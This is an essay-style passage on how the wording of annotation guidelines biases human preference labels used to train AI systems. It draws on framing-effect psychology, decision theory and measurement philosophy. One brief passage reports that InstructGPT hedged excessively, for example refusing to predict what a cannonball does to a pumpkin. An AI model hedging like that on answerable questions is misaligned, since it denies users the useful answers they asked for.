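Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, suggest a seemingly simpler criterion: "guideline bias" covers only the effects that a guideline's designers did not intend. They point out that guidelines exist to prime raters, so influence alone can't be a fault.

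Their main example comes from a collection of conversations about films, in which a person playing a digital assistant asked users about their tastes. The instructions for the assistants contained 324 words, 20 of which (6%) were forms of "like". More than half of the sentences had one. The assistants then used "like" in their opening turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of users also used it in their first reply.

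Hansen and Søgaard trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise when a user was expressing a preference. It scored 79.1 out of 100 on conversations it had not seen. Replacing the verb "like" in these conversations with "love" made almost no difference (78.8), but replacing it with "am out of this world passionate about" reduced the score to 73.8. On 211 Reddit sentences about films, the model scored 65.9.

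The repetition of "like" seems to explain most of the drop on the "passionate" sentences but little of the drop on Reddit. When Hansen and Søgaard replaced about a fifth of the "likes" in the training conversations and retrained the model, its score rose to 78.2 on the "passionate" sentences but only to 67.5 on Reddit. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from other differences between spoken conversations and online comments.

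The example is also of limited use here because its instructions changed what people said, whereas a preference guideline changes how people judge responses that already exist. Hansen and Søgaard suggest that raters who see too many examples of one kind may judge other cases by analogy with them. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

Still, the criterion gives a sensible result for the film conversations. The designers wanted to learn how people talk about films, and presumably didn't mean to teach them to say "like". The criterion also works fairly well for extension, where the designers' judgement is the target. If they deliberately add a rule that medical answers should be cautious, and raters switch from A to B as a result, that is what the designers wanted.

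Hansen and Søgaard's definition of guideline bias works less well for the other roles, because designers can intend an effect that distorts the labels. A company that wants to show that patients prefer cautious answers might ask, "Which answer would a responsible person rather receive?", knowing that few people like to think of themselves as irresponsible. The effect is intended, so it isn't guideline bias by this definition, but the labels are poor evidence of what patients prefer. Coyne warns of a similar problem when companies present labels as the independent judgement of experts or the public while keeping much of the control themselves. If the system later causes harm, the companies may seem less responsible for it than they are.

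An instruction can also have effects that its designers didn't intend. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, although the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

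Under the criterion of intent, this hedging would be guideline bias. But the raters may have followed the instruction exactly. If so, the fault was a gap in the definition, which didn't limit humility to questions that are actually uncertain. The criterion groups such gaps with accidental nudges, although fixing a gap takes a better definition and fixing a nudge takes more neutral wording.

Unintended effects can also be harmless. The film model performed almost as well when "love" replaced "like", and a developer who only needed it to handle such ordinary variations could have ignored the repetition. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Annotator*, 2022) found similar repetition in 14 datasets for testing language understanding. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a pattern of words, and about 61% of the items in the finished datasets followed it.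 In one set of questions about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote.

Parmar and colleagues worry that models may learn the instructions instead of the task, but the damage varied widely. When they trained the larger of their two main models on complete datasets, it scored less than 3% lower on average on questions that didn't follow the pattern, and on some datasets it scored slightly higher on them. When they trained a model for numerical reasoning only on questions that followed the pattern, it scored 75.7 on similar questions but 31.8 on the rest. The same unintended effect may therefore be anything from trivial to disastrous, depending on how the data is used.

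Finally, designers can change the construct by accident. Someone might replace "Which is better?" with "Which would you rather receive?" only because it sounds friendlier, believing that the two questions mean the same thing. If raters then start to say what they want for themselves, the labels change in a way the designer didn't intend, but the raters haven't made a mistake, because they answered the question they were given.

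## When do two wordings ask the same question?

Equivalence looks like a promising criterion for framing bias, with a change in labels counting as bias only if the old and new wordings are equivalent. "Which is better?" and "Which would you rather receive?" differ in meaning, so by this criterion a change in labels after replacing the first with the second isn't framing bias, even if the designer thought they meant the same. The criterion applies regardless of what anyone intended, but its results depend on what "equivalent" means, and psychologists and philosophers have made that standard stricter several times since the 1980s.

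### The same facts

For Tversky and Kahneman, two descriptions are equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as versions of the same problem. Description invariance requires that person to choose the same way under both, even if they never reflect. According to Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Tversky and Kahneman thought this requirement so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it.

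Their best-known example concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Gold and List (2004) give the figures in *Framing as Path Dependence*. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

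The two versions are logically equivalent, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Questions are neither true nor false, so for guidelines we call two questions logically equivalent if any answer to one settles the answer to the other. "Which is better?" is equivalent in this sense to "Which is less bad?" but not to "Which would you rather receive?", as the nurse in the ibuprofen example showed.

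Even when two wordings give exact numbers, people disagree about whether they are logically equivalent. Some researchers argue that "200 people will be saved" naturally means "at least 200", in which case it does not imply that 400 will die. When the psychologist Kühberger described the certain programme in full by adding that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that the "at least" reading explains much, because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where few people would take a sure gain to be a minimum.

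### The same information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that logical equivalence is too weak a standard. They proposed the stricter standard of information equivalence, because a listener who can infer something relevant from the speaker's choice of words may sensibly respond differently to two logically equivalent wordings.

In an earlier study, people playing the supervisors of research teams gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie built on this study in an experiment that tested how people choose which number to report. They gave participants a description of a team with either very impressive or very unimpressive members and achievements, and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to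 mention the number of successes when the team was strong. A manager who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team, although the number of failures is the same either way.

A speaker's wording can also reveal what they are comparing something with. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full.

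These experiments show that the wording carries information, but not that this information causes framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment that tested whether it does, using descriptions of a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". One group rated the player more highly after reading "made". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group read both percentages, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly if that guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference about typical players was enough to produce the effect, even in people who had not seen a one-sided description. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, were much less affected by the wording.

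Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found that people who are good at inferring what a wording implies are more prone to one kind of framing effect. They had 597 adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths, and then say which group was naturally more skilled. Some read that girls do "just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard, and others read the reverse. Among participants who did not cite this comparison as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first wording and 35% after the second. The gap was smaller among those who did cite it (51% and 29%). They also tested how well participants drew such inferences about fictional groups. On this test, where guessing would give 50%, those who had chosen the group their version made the standard averaged 80%, and the rest averaged 70%.

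It would therefore be unfair to blame such effects on carelessness. But a wording can invite a reasonable inference that is false. The report described equal performance, so the evidence in front of these skilful readers did not support what they inferred.

### The same thing, as far as the reader knows

Philosophers usually state description invariance for someone who knows everything. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) adapts it for people who don't, by asking whether they recognize that two descriptions are equivalent and whether they judge the same object under both.

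Her first example is a history student who admires Cicero's speeches but not Tully's, unaware that Cicero and Tully are the same man. The student is ignorant but not irrational. In contrast, a customer who has just tried on a yellow dress might rate its fit more highly if the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" rather than "the yellow one". She doesn't know that both descriptions refer to the same dress, but that doesn't excuse the difference in her ratings, because the brand gives her no information about the fit. Ignorance excuses judging two descriptions differently only if the person thinks that they might refer to different things and that this would matter to the judgement.

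Fisher also rejects Tversky and Kahneman's appeal to reflection, at least without better evidence for it. Reading two descriptions side by side may change how people interpret them. Someone who reads only that a player made 40% of his shots might take this to mean at least 40%. Next to "missed 60%", the same phrase clearly means exactly 40%, but the earlier reading wasn't necessarily a mistake. Fisher admits that this is speculative, but the warning applies to guidelines. A designer knows that "less bad" has replaced "better", while a rater normally sees only one version. Raters who later see both and agree that they mean the same may still interpret them differently when reading each alone.

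What counts as the object is harder to settle. A player's performance could be just the 40%, in which case "made" and "missed" describe the same performance but suggest different things about the league. It could also include the fact that 40% is good for that league, in which case the two words may describe different performances. These views resemble a device that the philosopher John Broome has discussed for other apparent inconsistencies in choice. Fisher doesn't choose between them. She adds a clause to the principle so that it also permits different judgements when a person believes the context might differ in a way that matters.

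Raters face the same ambiguity. A preference label could be about the text of a response, or about the text as a particular reader would receive it. If it is about the text as received, "Which is better?" and "Which would you rather receive?" are different questions, because the reader is a user in the first and the rater in the second.

### The order in which people consider things

Wording might also change a judgement without giving the reader any information. In Gold and List's model of how this could happen, a person considers a series of propositions one at a time. The person has an initial disposition towards each, meaning the view they would take if they considered it alone. If the propositions they have already accepted logically settle the next one, they accept what follows. Otherwise they go by their disposition.

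In the disease problem, suppose that someone is disposed to accept two principles: that it is not worth risking that nobody will be saved, and that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. They also accept the facts about both programmes. When they read the version about lives saved, they first think that one programme is sure to save people while the other may save nobody. Together with the first principle, this implies that the certain programme is better, and they stop there. When they read the version about deaths, they first think that one programme is sure to condemn people while the other may not. Together with the second principle, this implies that the gamble is better. Both arguments are valid, but their conclusions contradict each other.

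Gold and List identify two conditions for a framing effect. The logical condition is that the person's dispositions conflict, so that some imply one choice and others imply the opposite. The empirical condition is that the two wordings make the person consider the propositions in different orders. Gold and List prove that, in their model, the order can affect the decision if and only if the dispositions conflict. They largely leave the question of when the empirical condition holds to further research.

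This is probably the clearest available picture of what framing bias in labels would look like. Suppose a rater believes that medical answers should mention known dangers and should not give strangers advice they could misapply. The blunt answer about ibuprofen satisfies the first belief, and the cautious answer satisfies the second. If "Which is better?" makes the rater think of completeness and "Which is less bad?" makes the same rater think of misuse, the labels will differ even though the construct is the same and the rater has learned nothing new. A rule about which belief should prevail would remove both the conflict and the influence of order. The InstructGPT rules for "high stakes" subjects did something like this.

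The order of items in a guideline can also be informative. The HelpSteer3 guidelines put overall helpfulness first because it was the top priority. A rater who gives extra weight to the first item in another list may be guessing the requester's priorities correctly, or may only be repeating the first thing that came to mind.

Gold and List extend the account to cases in which the description stays the same but people answer in a different way. In one experiment, people compared two candidates for an engineering job, each scored on technical knowledge and human relations. When they chose between the candidates, 65% picked the one with more technical knowledge. In another version, one score was missing and people filled in the number that would make the candidates equally suitable. Their answers implied that only 34% would have rated the technical candidate higher. One explanation is that people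 who choose concentrate on the most prominent quality, while people who supply a number weigh the qualities against each other. Developers collect preference labels both as choices and as scores, and the two methods may give different results even when raters share a single definition of "better".

### Is "forbid" the same as "not allow"?

In an experiment published in 1941, the survey researcher Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. *Forbid Or Allow?* (Frankovic) reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the results as 62% and 46%, a smaller gap in the same direction.

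By Frankovic's figures, 46% of the second group did not choose to forbid the speeches. Because Rugg had divided the sample at random, at least 21% of people (75 + 46 − 100) would apparently have declined both to allow the speeches and to forbid them. If "forbid" means "not allow", these people would have contradicted themselves.

The effect is robust, but it does not appear with every question. Klein and colleagues replicated it in a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. Frankovic, however, cites a 1989 American survey in which 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it. In the same survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them.

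Whether the two questions are equivalent depends on what "allow" means. Frankovic suggests it may imply approval as well as permission. Someone who thinks the government should neither endorse a speech nor ban it can then consistently answer "no" to both questions. She also suggests that people without strong opinions may avoid answering "yes" to either question.

Bregje Holleman's research supports a position in between. In two experiments, on the environment and on ethnic groups, Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found that questions with either verb measure the same attitude but that people express it differently on the answer scale. A common explanation is that people with moderate views find "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme. After ten more experiments, Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, concluded that this explains only part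 of the asymmetry and that answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings.

Suppose a developer asks one group of raters, "Should we allow the assistant to give this answer?" and another, "Should we forbid the assistant to give this answer?" If Holleman's findings carry over, the groups will feel the same about each answer, but the first will reject more of them. The two questions would then measure the same construct with different cut-offs between acceptable and unacceptable. The difference may not matter much to a developer who only wants to rank the answers, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to report the percentage that are unacceptable, unless the guideline defines the cut-off.

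Two wordings can also be equivalent for some readers and not for others. In an American survey in 1974, 65.8% of people said that someone who opposed religion should be allowed to speak in their community. When the question was about allowing such a person "the freedom to speak", 71.7% agreed. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022). The extra words raised approval in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They attribute this difference to how prominent freedom is as a national value. A developer who tests two guidelines on American raters and finds no difference therefore can't assume that the guidelines will be equivalent for raters elsewhere.

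### Can it be rational to answer differently?

Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Rational framing effects* that people can rationally value something differently under two descriptions even when they know the descriptions are equivalent. In the discussion so far, responding differently to equivalent wordings has seemed like a fault, and the disagreement has been about which wordings are equivalent.

One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences "quasi-cyclical" and thinks they can be rational when important values conflict. He doesn't defend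 the classic laboratory effects in this way, because the people in those experiments typically don't notice that the descriptions are equivalent.

An obvious objection is that someone who knows both descriptions can set them aside and form a preference about the act itself. Bermúdez replies that nobody chooses between undescribed outcomes, since we always think of our options in some way. This seems true, but Agamemnon could think of the act in both ways at once, as obeying a goddess by killing his daughter, and compare that with failing his fleet. *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (2022) makes a similar criticism, that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. If so, Agamemnon's choice is an ordinary kind of trade-off, though a terrible one.

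Other critics think Bermúdez moves too quickly. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that he says too little about whether the descriptions used in framing experiments are equivalent. Fisher sees little reason to relax description invariance to fit human behaviour until someone shows that people systematically violate it.

Bermúdez could still answer that Agamemnon has no way of weighing a goddess against a daughter, so putting both into one description doesn't help him choose. That may well be right, but it suggests that Agamemnon has no overall preference, not that he has two conflicting ones.

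### When there is no settled preference

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish errors, which break a rule of rationality in the laboratory, from mistakes, which lead to bad results in real life. They argue that typical framing effects are neither, because description invariance rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is information equivalence. The second is that a rational person has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

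To adapt one of their examples, suppose a rater thinks that a point of correctness is worth somewhere between two and three points of clarity, and has no more precise view. Response X scores 5 for correctness and 5 for clarity. It is better than a response that scores 4 and 6, which gains one point of clarity but loses a point of correctness worth at least two. Response Y scores 4 and 7.5. The rater's values don't determine whether its extra 2.5 points of clarity make up for the lost point of correctness. If the rater chooses X when asked which response is "better" and Y when asked which is "less bad", neither choice conflicts with those values.

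Having no preference because the exchange rate is vague is different from being indifferent. An exactly indifferent rater would prefer X if it were made slightly clearer, but a rater with a vague exchange rate might still have no preference.

Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them. McKenzie and colleagues tested this claim. In one experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". After seeing the two descriptions together, 15% changed a rating. Those who had shown the effect thought it slightly reasonable to rate the beef differently (an average of 6.4 on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6), while the others thought it less reasonable (3.3). Participants then read arguments for and against description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should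 lead to the same judgment, and only 2% changed their ratings. In another experiment, just over half thought it would be good for a patient to be influenced by whether a doctor mentioned the cure rate or the failure rate.

These results cast doubt on Kahneman's claim but don't refute it in every case. Fisher cites earlier studies in which people usually gave consistent answers once they had considered both descriptions. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments.

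Even if McKenzie and colleagues are right, developers can't ignore framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues ask whether a person has chosen badly, but a developer needs to know whether the labels capture the construct, and sensible raters can give labels that don't. If raters have no settled preference between X and Y, one wording might produce 60 votes out of 100 for X and another 40. A reward model trained on either set would learn a preference that depended on the wording. This is framing bias because the construct has not changed, but there is no true figure for a more neutral question to recover.

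### A guideline is a message

Raters have good reason to look for hints about what the requester wants. The requester wrote the guideline to tell them what to do, and their future work may depend on the requester's approval. Holmes and colleagues, for example, recruited only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on at least 100 earlier studies.

Raters can learn from the answer options as well as the instructions. Klein and colleagues also repeated a 1985 experiment that asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people were given options ranging from half an hour or less to over two and a half hours, while others were given options ranging from two and a half hours or less to over four and a half. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours, apparently because people took the range of options as a guide to what was normal. A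 harmfulness scale with one option for "harmless" and six for degrees of harm might suggest to raters that most responses are harmful.

Assigning guidelines at random doesn't solve the problem, because the raters don't know the assignment was random. They will reasonably assume that someone chose the wording for a purpose, even though the researcher knows that the choice carries no information.

Some edits must be close to information equivalent. Frankovic mentions that recent polls found no difference between calling Giuliani "Rudolph" and calling him "Rudy". Sher and McKenzie's entry points out that we can usually check logical equivalence by inspecting the two wordings, but to check information equivalence we have to study how people choose their words in practice.

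A wording can bias labels even if it is not information-equivalent to the original. "Which answer would a responsible person rather receive?" is an obvious leading question, but it is not equivalent to the plain question because it gives the rater a strong hint. If bias required information equivalence, we would have to exclude this example and almost every other edit to a guideline. Information equivalence is a good standard for deciding whether a listener has been irrational, but to decide whether a label is biased, we also need to know what the rater inferred.

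### What the requester means and what the requester hopes for

Suppose a guideline for comparing medical answers includes the sentence, "We have worked hard to make our new assistant more cautious." One rater infers that caution is part of what the requester means by "better". Another infers that the requester would like the new assistant to win. Both choose the more cautious answer to a question about ibuprofen. The first rater's inference is about the construct, and if that inference is correct, the rater has applied the guideline properly. The second rater has only given the label that the requester seemed to want.

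A rough way to tell whether wording defines what is measured or biases the labels is to imagine what annotators infer from it as an explicit instruction. The requester could add "Count caution in favour of a medical answer" and still find the labels useful. Adding "Choose our new assistant's answers" would make the comparison pointless, because its purpose was to find out whether those answers were better.

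Wording causes bias mostly when raters infer from it which answer is hoped for, but it can also lead them to false conclusions about the responses themselves. "Which is less bad?" suggests that both answers are poor, much as "30 successes" suggests a strong team. Raters would be right to infer this if a pharmacist had read both answers and chosen those words deliberately. But whoever writes a general guideline has usually not seen the answers. A rater who marks both down because of the wording has then been misled, even though the construct is the same and nobody hoped for a particular answer.

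Raters can also be wrong about the construct. An inattentive rater who takes "less bad" to mean that only factual errors matter has misread the guideline, but if nearly every careful reader takes it that way, it is more accurate to say that the designer has accidentally asked for a different construct. There is no sharp line between these cases, and the guideline's author will have trouble telling them apart because they already know what the words were supposed to mean.

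The answer the designers hope for is sometimes relevant. When raters are extending the designers' judgement, the correct label is the one the designers would choose, so a rater who guesses it has labelled correctly. But the designers have not seen most of the responses, so for most pairs they have no particular answer in mind, only a general hope that their new system will do well.

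## Could every wording effect be called a change of construct?

If a designer accidentally asks for a different construct, the raters have done nothing wrong. But someone could use the same defense for any change in labels. A company whose leading question produced flattering results could say that its raters answered the question they were asked. If that defense were always valid, framing bias would not exist.

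### How bias disappears

Let L(w) be the percentage of raters who choose answer A under wording w, averaged over so many raters that chance no longer matters. Let T(w) be the percentage who would choose A if all of them understood the question, answered that question and made no mistakes. The bias of the wording is the gap between the two:

b(w) = L(w) − T(w)

The difference in labels between two wordings, v and w, then has two parts:

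L(w) − L(v) = [T(w) − T(v)] + [b(w) − b(v)]

The first bracket is specification and the second is framing bias. In the ibuprofen example, the two brackets add up to the 15-point fall between "Which is better?" and "Which would you rather receive?", but we don't know how much each contributes.

Suppose someone defines T(w) as whatever raters report under w. Then T(w) equals L(w), and b(w) is zero for every wording. The second bracket is therefore zero, and the whole 15-point fall is attributed to specification. No data could count against this result, because it follows from the definition. It would hold even if the guideline just said "Choose A". Nearly everyone would choose A, and the labels would count as an unbiased measure of what raters choose under that instruction.

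A developer who accepted this definition would still have a reason to check reliability, since a sample of 100 raters could miss L(w) by chance, but would have nothing left to check about validity.

Few people would define a construct this way on purpose, but it is easy to do by accident when the labels are supposed to record preferences, because the developer then wants to know the raters' own answers. Raters can still misreport their preferences. For example, a rater might prefer to receive the blunt answer but pick the cautious one to seem responsible.

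### Splitting outcomes

John Broome described a similar problem for decision theorists in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Most theories of rational choice require preferences to be transitive: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who seems to break this rule for good reasons.

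Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, not cowardly.) His preferences are therefore circular.

The usual way to defend Maurice is to count "staying at home" as two outcomes, one in which he is a coward and one in which he isn't. His preferences are then no longer circular, because he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home with cowardice.

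Broome worried that this repair would remove any circle of preferences. Filipović illustrates the problem with Herb, an investor who only wants the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes Fiat whenever Volkswagen is also on offer. He can remove the circle by splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. If people may split outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity rules out nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory in that case as "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality.

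Defining a construct as "better, when the question is w" is like defining an outcome as "Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen". Both definitions include the circumstance whose influence we wanted to examine.

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice can count it as a separate outcome. Herb can't do the same, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else he could have bought. In another version, which Broome thinks is equivalent, people may split outcomes however they like but must be indifferent between the pieces unless there is a good reason to prefer one. For labels, a developer could then give every wording its own construct, but would have to treat T(w) and T(v) as equal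 unless there was a reason for them to differ. Without such a reason, any gap between L(w) and L(v) would be framing bias.

### Can we just accept the chooser's own description?

Broome used the argument against a view, inspired by Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and that rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. His remedy contradicts that view because it implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves.

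Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the problem lies outside decision theory. Decision theorists start from a description of the choice and assume that it includes everything the person cares about. For example, a textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball might list only sums of money as outcomes. If the person also enjoys seeing a red ball, the description is incomplete and needs correcting before anyone judges the bet. Maurice therefore can't claim that both descriptions of his choice are complete. His preferences are irrational if he cares only about the three destinations, but rational if he also cares about cowardice.

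Mamou thinks that choosing the right description is a job for a separate theory from the one that judges decisions. If one theory did both, we could excuse any bad decision by blaming the description. He makes the same point about the disease problem, where we can call people's choices inconsistent only if we assume that, for them, "be saved" and "not die" describe the same outcome.

Filipović objects that this doesn't deal with Herb, who sincerely cares whether Fiat appears next to Volkswagen and so would list four outcomes from the start. The philosopher James Dreier proposed testing Maurice with a choice he could never face, between the mountains and staying at home without being a coward. If Maurice would still choose the mountains, splitting the outcome hasn't removed the circle in his preferences. Filipović objects that Herb could easily pass an equivalent test by saying that he prefers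 "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen.

Mamou's reply is still useful for annotation, because a developer who writes down the construct before collecting labels can't switch to a more convenient one afterwards. But we can't use the reply to object to a developer who declares in advance that every wording has its own construct.

### One concept for each instrument

Some physicists once defended a similar position. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, a view now called operationalism. We find the length of a house by counting how many times a measuring rod fits along it. We could measure a slow street car the same way after boarding it, but we would need another procedure for something as fast as a cathode particle. Bridgman concluded that the two procedures define two concepts, which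 strictly should have different names. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) calls them "length-1" and "length-2".

Bridgman had good reasons to be careful. Before Einstein, physicists had assumed that "simultaneous" meant the same thing for distant events as for nearby ones. In his own laboratory, Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down.

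Applied to guidelines, though, his view would mean that any two wordings define two different concepts, "helpful-1" and "helpful-2". The five screen layouts that Kern and colleagues tested would measure five kinds of hate speech.

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method defines its own concept, there is no point in asking whether the method is valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains. Setting T(w) equal to L(w) creates the same problem. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply endlessly, when scientists want a simple and unified account of the world. Guidelines would multiply constructs in the same way. If a designer can include or leave out each of ten sentences, there are 1,024 possible guidelines and therefore 1,024 constructs, few of which would be useful.

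Operationalism also makes it hard to explain what scientists mean by accuracy and error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* attributes this objection to realists, who think that quantities have values independent of how we measure them. Suppose a measuring rod gives a bridge's length as 100 metres and a laser gives it as 103. An engineer would want to know which is wrong, but if each instrument measures its own kind of length, the two readings don't conflict and both can be right.

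Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name for two procedures if they gave the same results, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. He later admitted that equating meaning with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context. But allowing one name when results agree doesn't help with guidelines, because we suspect framing bias only when results differ.

Under another rule, which Brian Ellis proposed in 1966, two procedures measure the same quantity if they put the objects in the same order (summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*). This works well for "forbid" and "allow" if they differ only in their cut-off. But if a leading question moves the requester's own answers up the ranking, the rule implies that the question measures a new quantity, when we want to be able to say that it measures the old one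 badly.

The work of the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood suggests that a measurement can be shown to be wrong even when there is no better instrument to check it against. Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, but no trustworthy thermometer worked at those temperatures, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank. The chemist John Daniell could still show that some of the figures were implausible. Chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it turns bright red, but Wedgwood's scale put its melting point at four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Daniell could make this criticism because the word "temperature" was already connected with fuel, fire and melting in ways that did not depend on Wedgwood's clay.

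"Better medical answer" also has connections of this kind. For example, whether an answer is better depends partly on whether patients who follow it damage their kidneys, however a guideline phrases the question.

One part of Bridgman's view is still worth keeping. He thought that when two procedures seem to measure the same thing, scientists should have to show that they do. The same caution could help developers who assume that "helpful" means the same thing in every guideline.

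### A test for counting constructs

We can adapt Broome's remedy to guidelines by counting two wordings as defining different constructs only if someone can state a difference between the constructs that matters for the use of the labels. The difference must concern what raters are judging, so "what people choose when we ask it this way" doesn't count. A large difference in the labels themselves isn't enough either, because a 15-point gap may matter a great deal to a developer even if it is an error.

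"Which is better?" and "Which would you rather receive?" usually pass, because what suits the rater may not suit the user. The difference matters to a developer whose assistant will advise strangers. It might not matter if the raters were judging an app's colour scheme and were typical of its users, because what suited them would probably suit the other users too.

"Which answer best fits the policy?" and "Which answer is better?" measure different things if the policy might be wrong. A developer checking whether an assistant follows the rules needs labels from the first question, while one deciding whether to change the rules needs labels from the second. But if the guideline has already defined "better" as "closer to the policy", the two questions mean the same thing, and any difference between their labels is framing bias.

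The test is most useful for "Which is less bad?" This wording may make raters look for faults, but that doesn't mean it measures a separate construct, because it changes what raters attend to and not which quality of the answers they judge. Whichever answer is better is also less bad, just as Fiat's return is the same whether or not Volkswagen is on offer. If 62% of raters chose A under this wording, the eight-point difference from the 70% for "Which is better?" would be framing bias, although we wouldn't know which wording caused it. A developer who wants raters to consider only possible harm is measuring a different construct, and should ask which answer is less harmful.

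The company with the leading question might argue that "Which answer would a responsible person rather receive?" measures a separate construct, what people think responsible patients want. The constructs do differ, and the difference would matter to a researcher studying social norms. But the company wanted to show what patients prefer, and the labels are biased for that use.

Passing the test establishes only that specification is a possible explanation for the change in labels, and the stated difference may not have caused it. Raters may have missed that "Which would you rather receive?" was about themselves, and chosen B more often for some other reason.

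### Who decides what matters?

Filipović thinks every remedy like Broome's faces a dilemma. If the person choosing decides which differences matter, almost any distinction is allowed, because the same interests that produced the circular preferences will also justify splitting the outcomes. If someone else decides, they need a further theory of which preferences are reasonable, and they can't derive one from consistency alone.

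He shows how hard this is with another version of Maurice, who this time prefers mountaineering because if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to visit any. If feeling silly counts as a difference between outcomes, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of Fiat shouldn't. But if it doesn't count, Maurice could fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

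Filipović himself suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that not every kind of decision requires transitivity. He points out that limits on splitting imposed from outside would depend on context anyway. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, and one could be rational and the other not.

That is awkward for a theory meant to cover all rational choice, but much less so for a guideline. Developers collect labels for some purpose, and that purpose can show which differences matter without a general theory of reasonable preferences. The same 15 points can acceptably be specification for one purpose and framing bias for another. The dilemma is also less severe for a guideline because the raters give the labels and someone else decides what counts as a separate construct, whereas Herb does both himself.

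The developer is the obvious person to decide whether a wording effect changes the construct or biases the labels, but has an interest in the result. Someone who has already seen the labels can usually think of a difference in construct that would make them look valid. The developer could prevent some of this by stating the purpose of the labels, and which differences matter for that purpose, before collecting any. If the raters have real authority over how the system behaves, the decision should be partly theirs.

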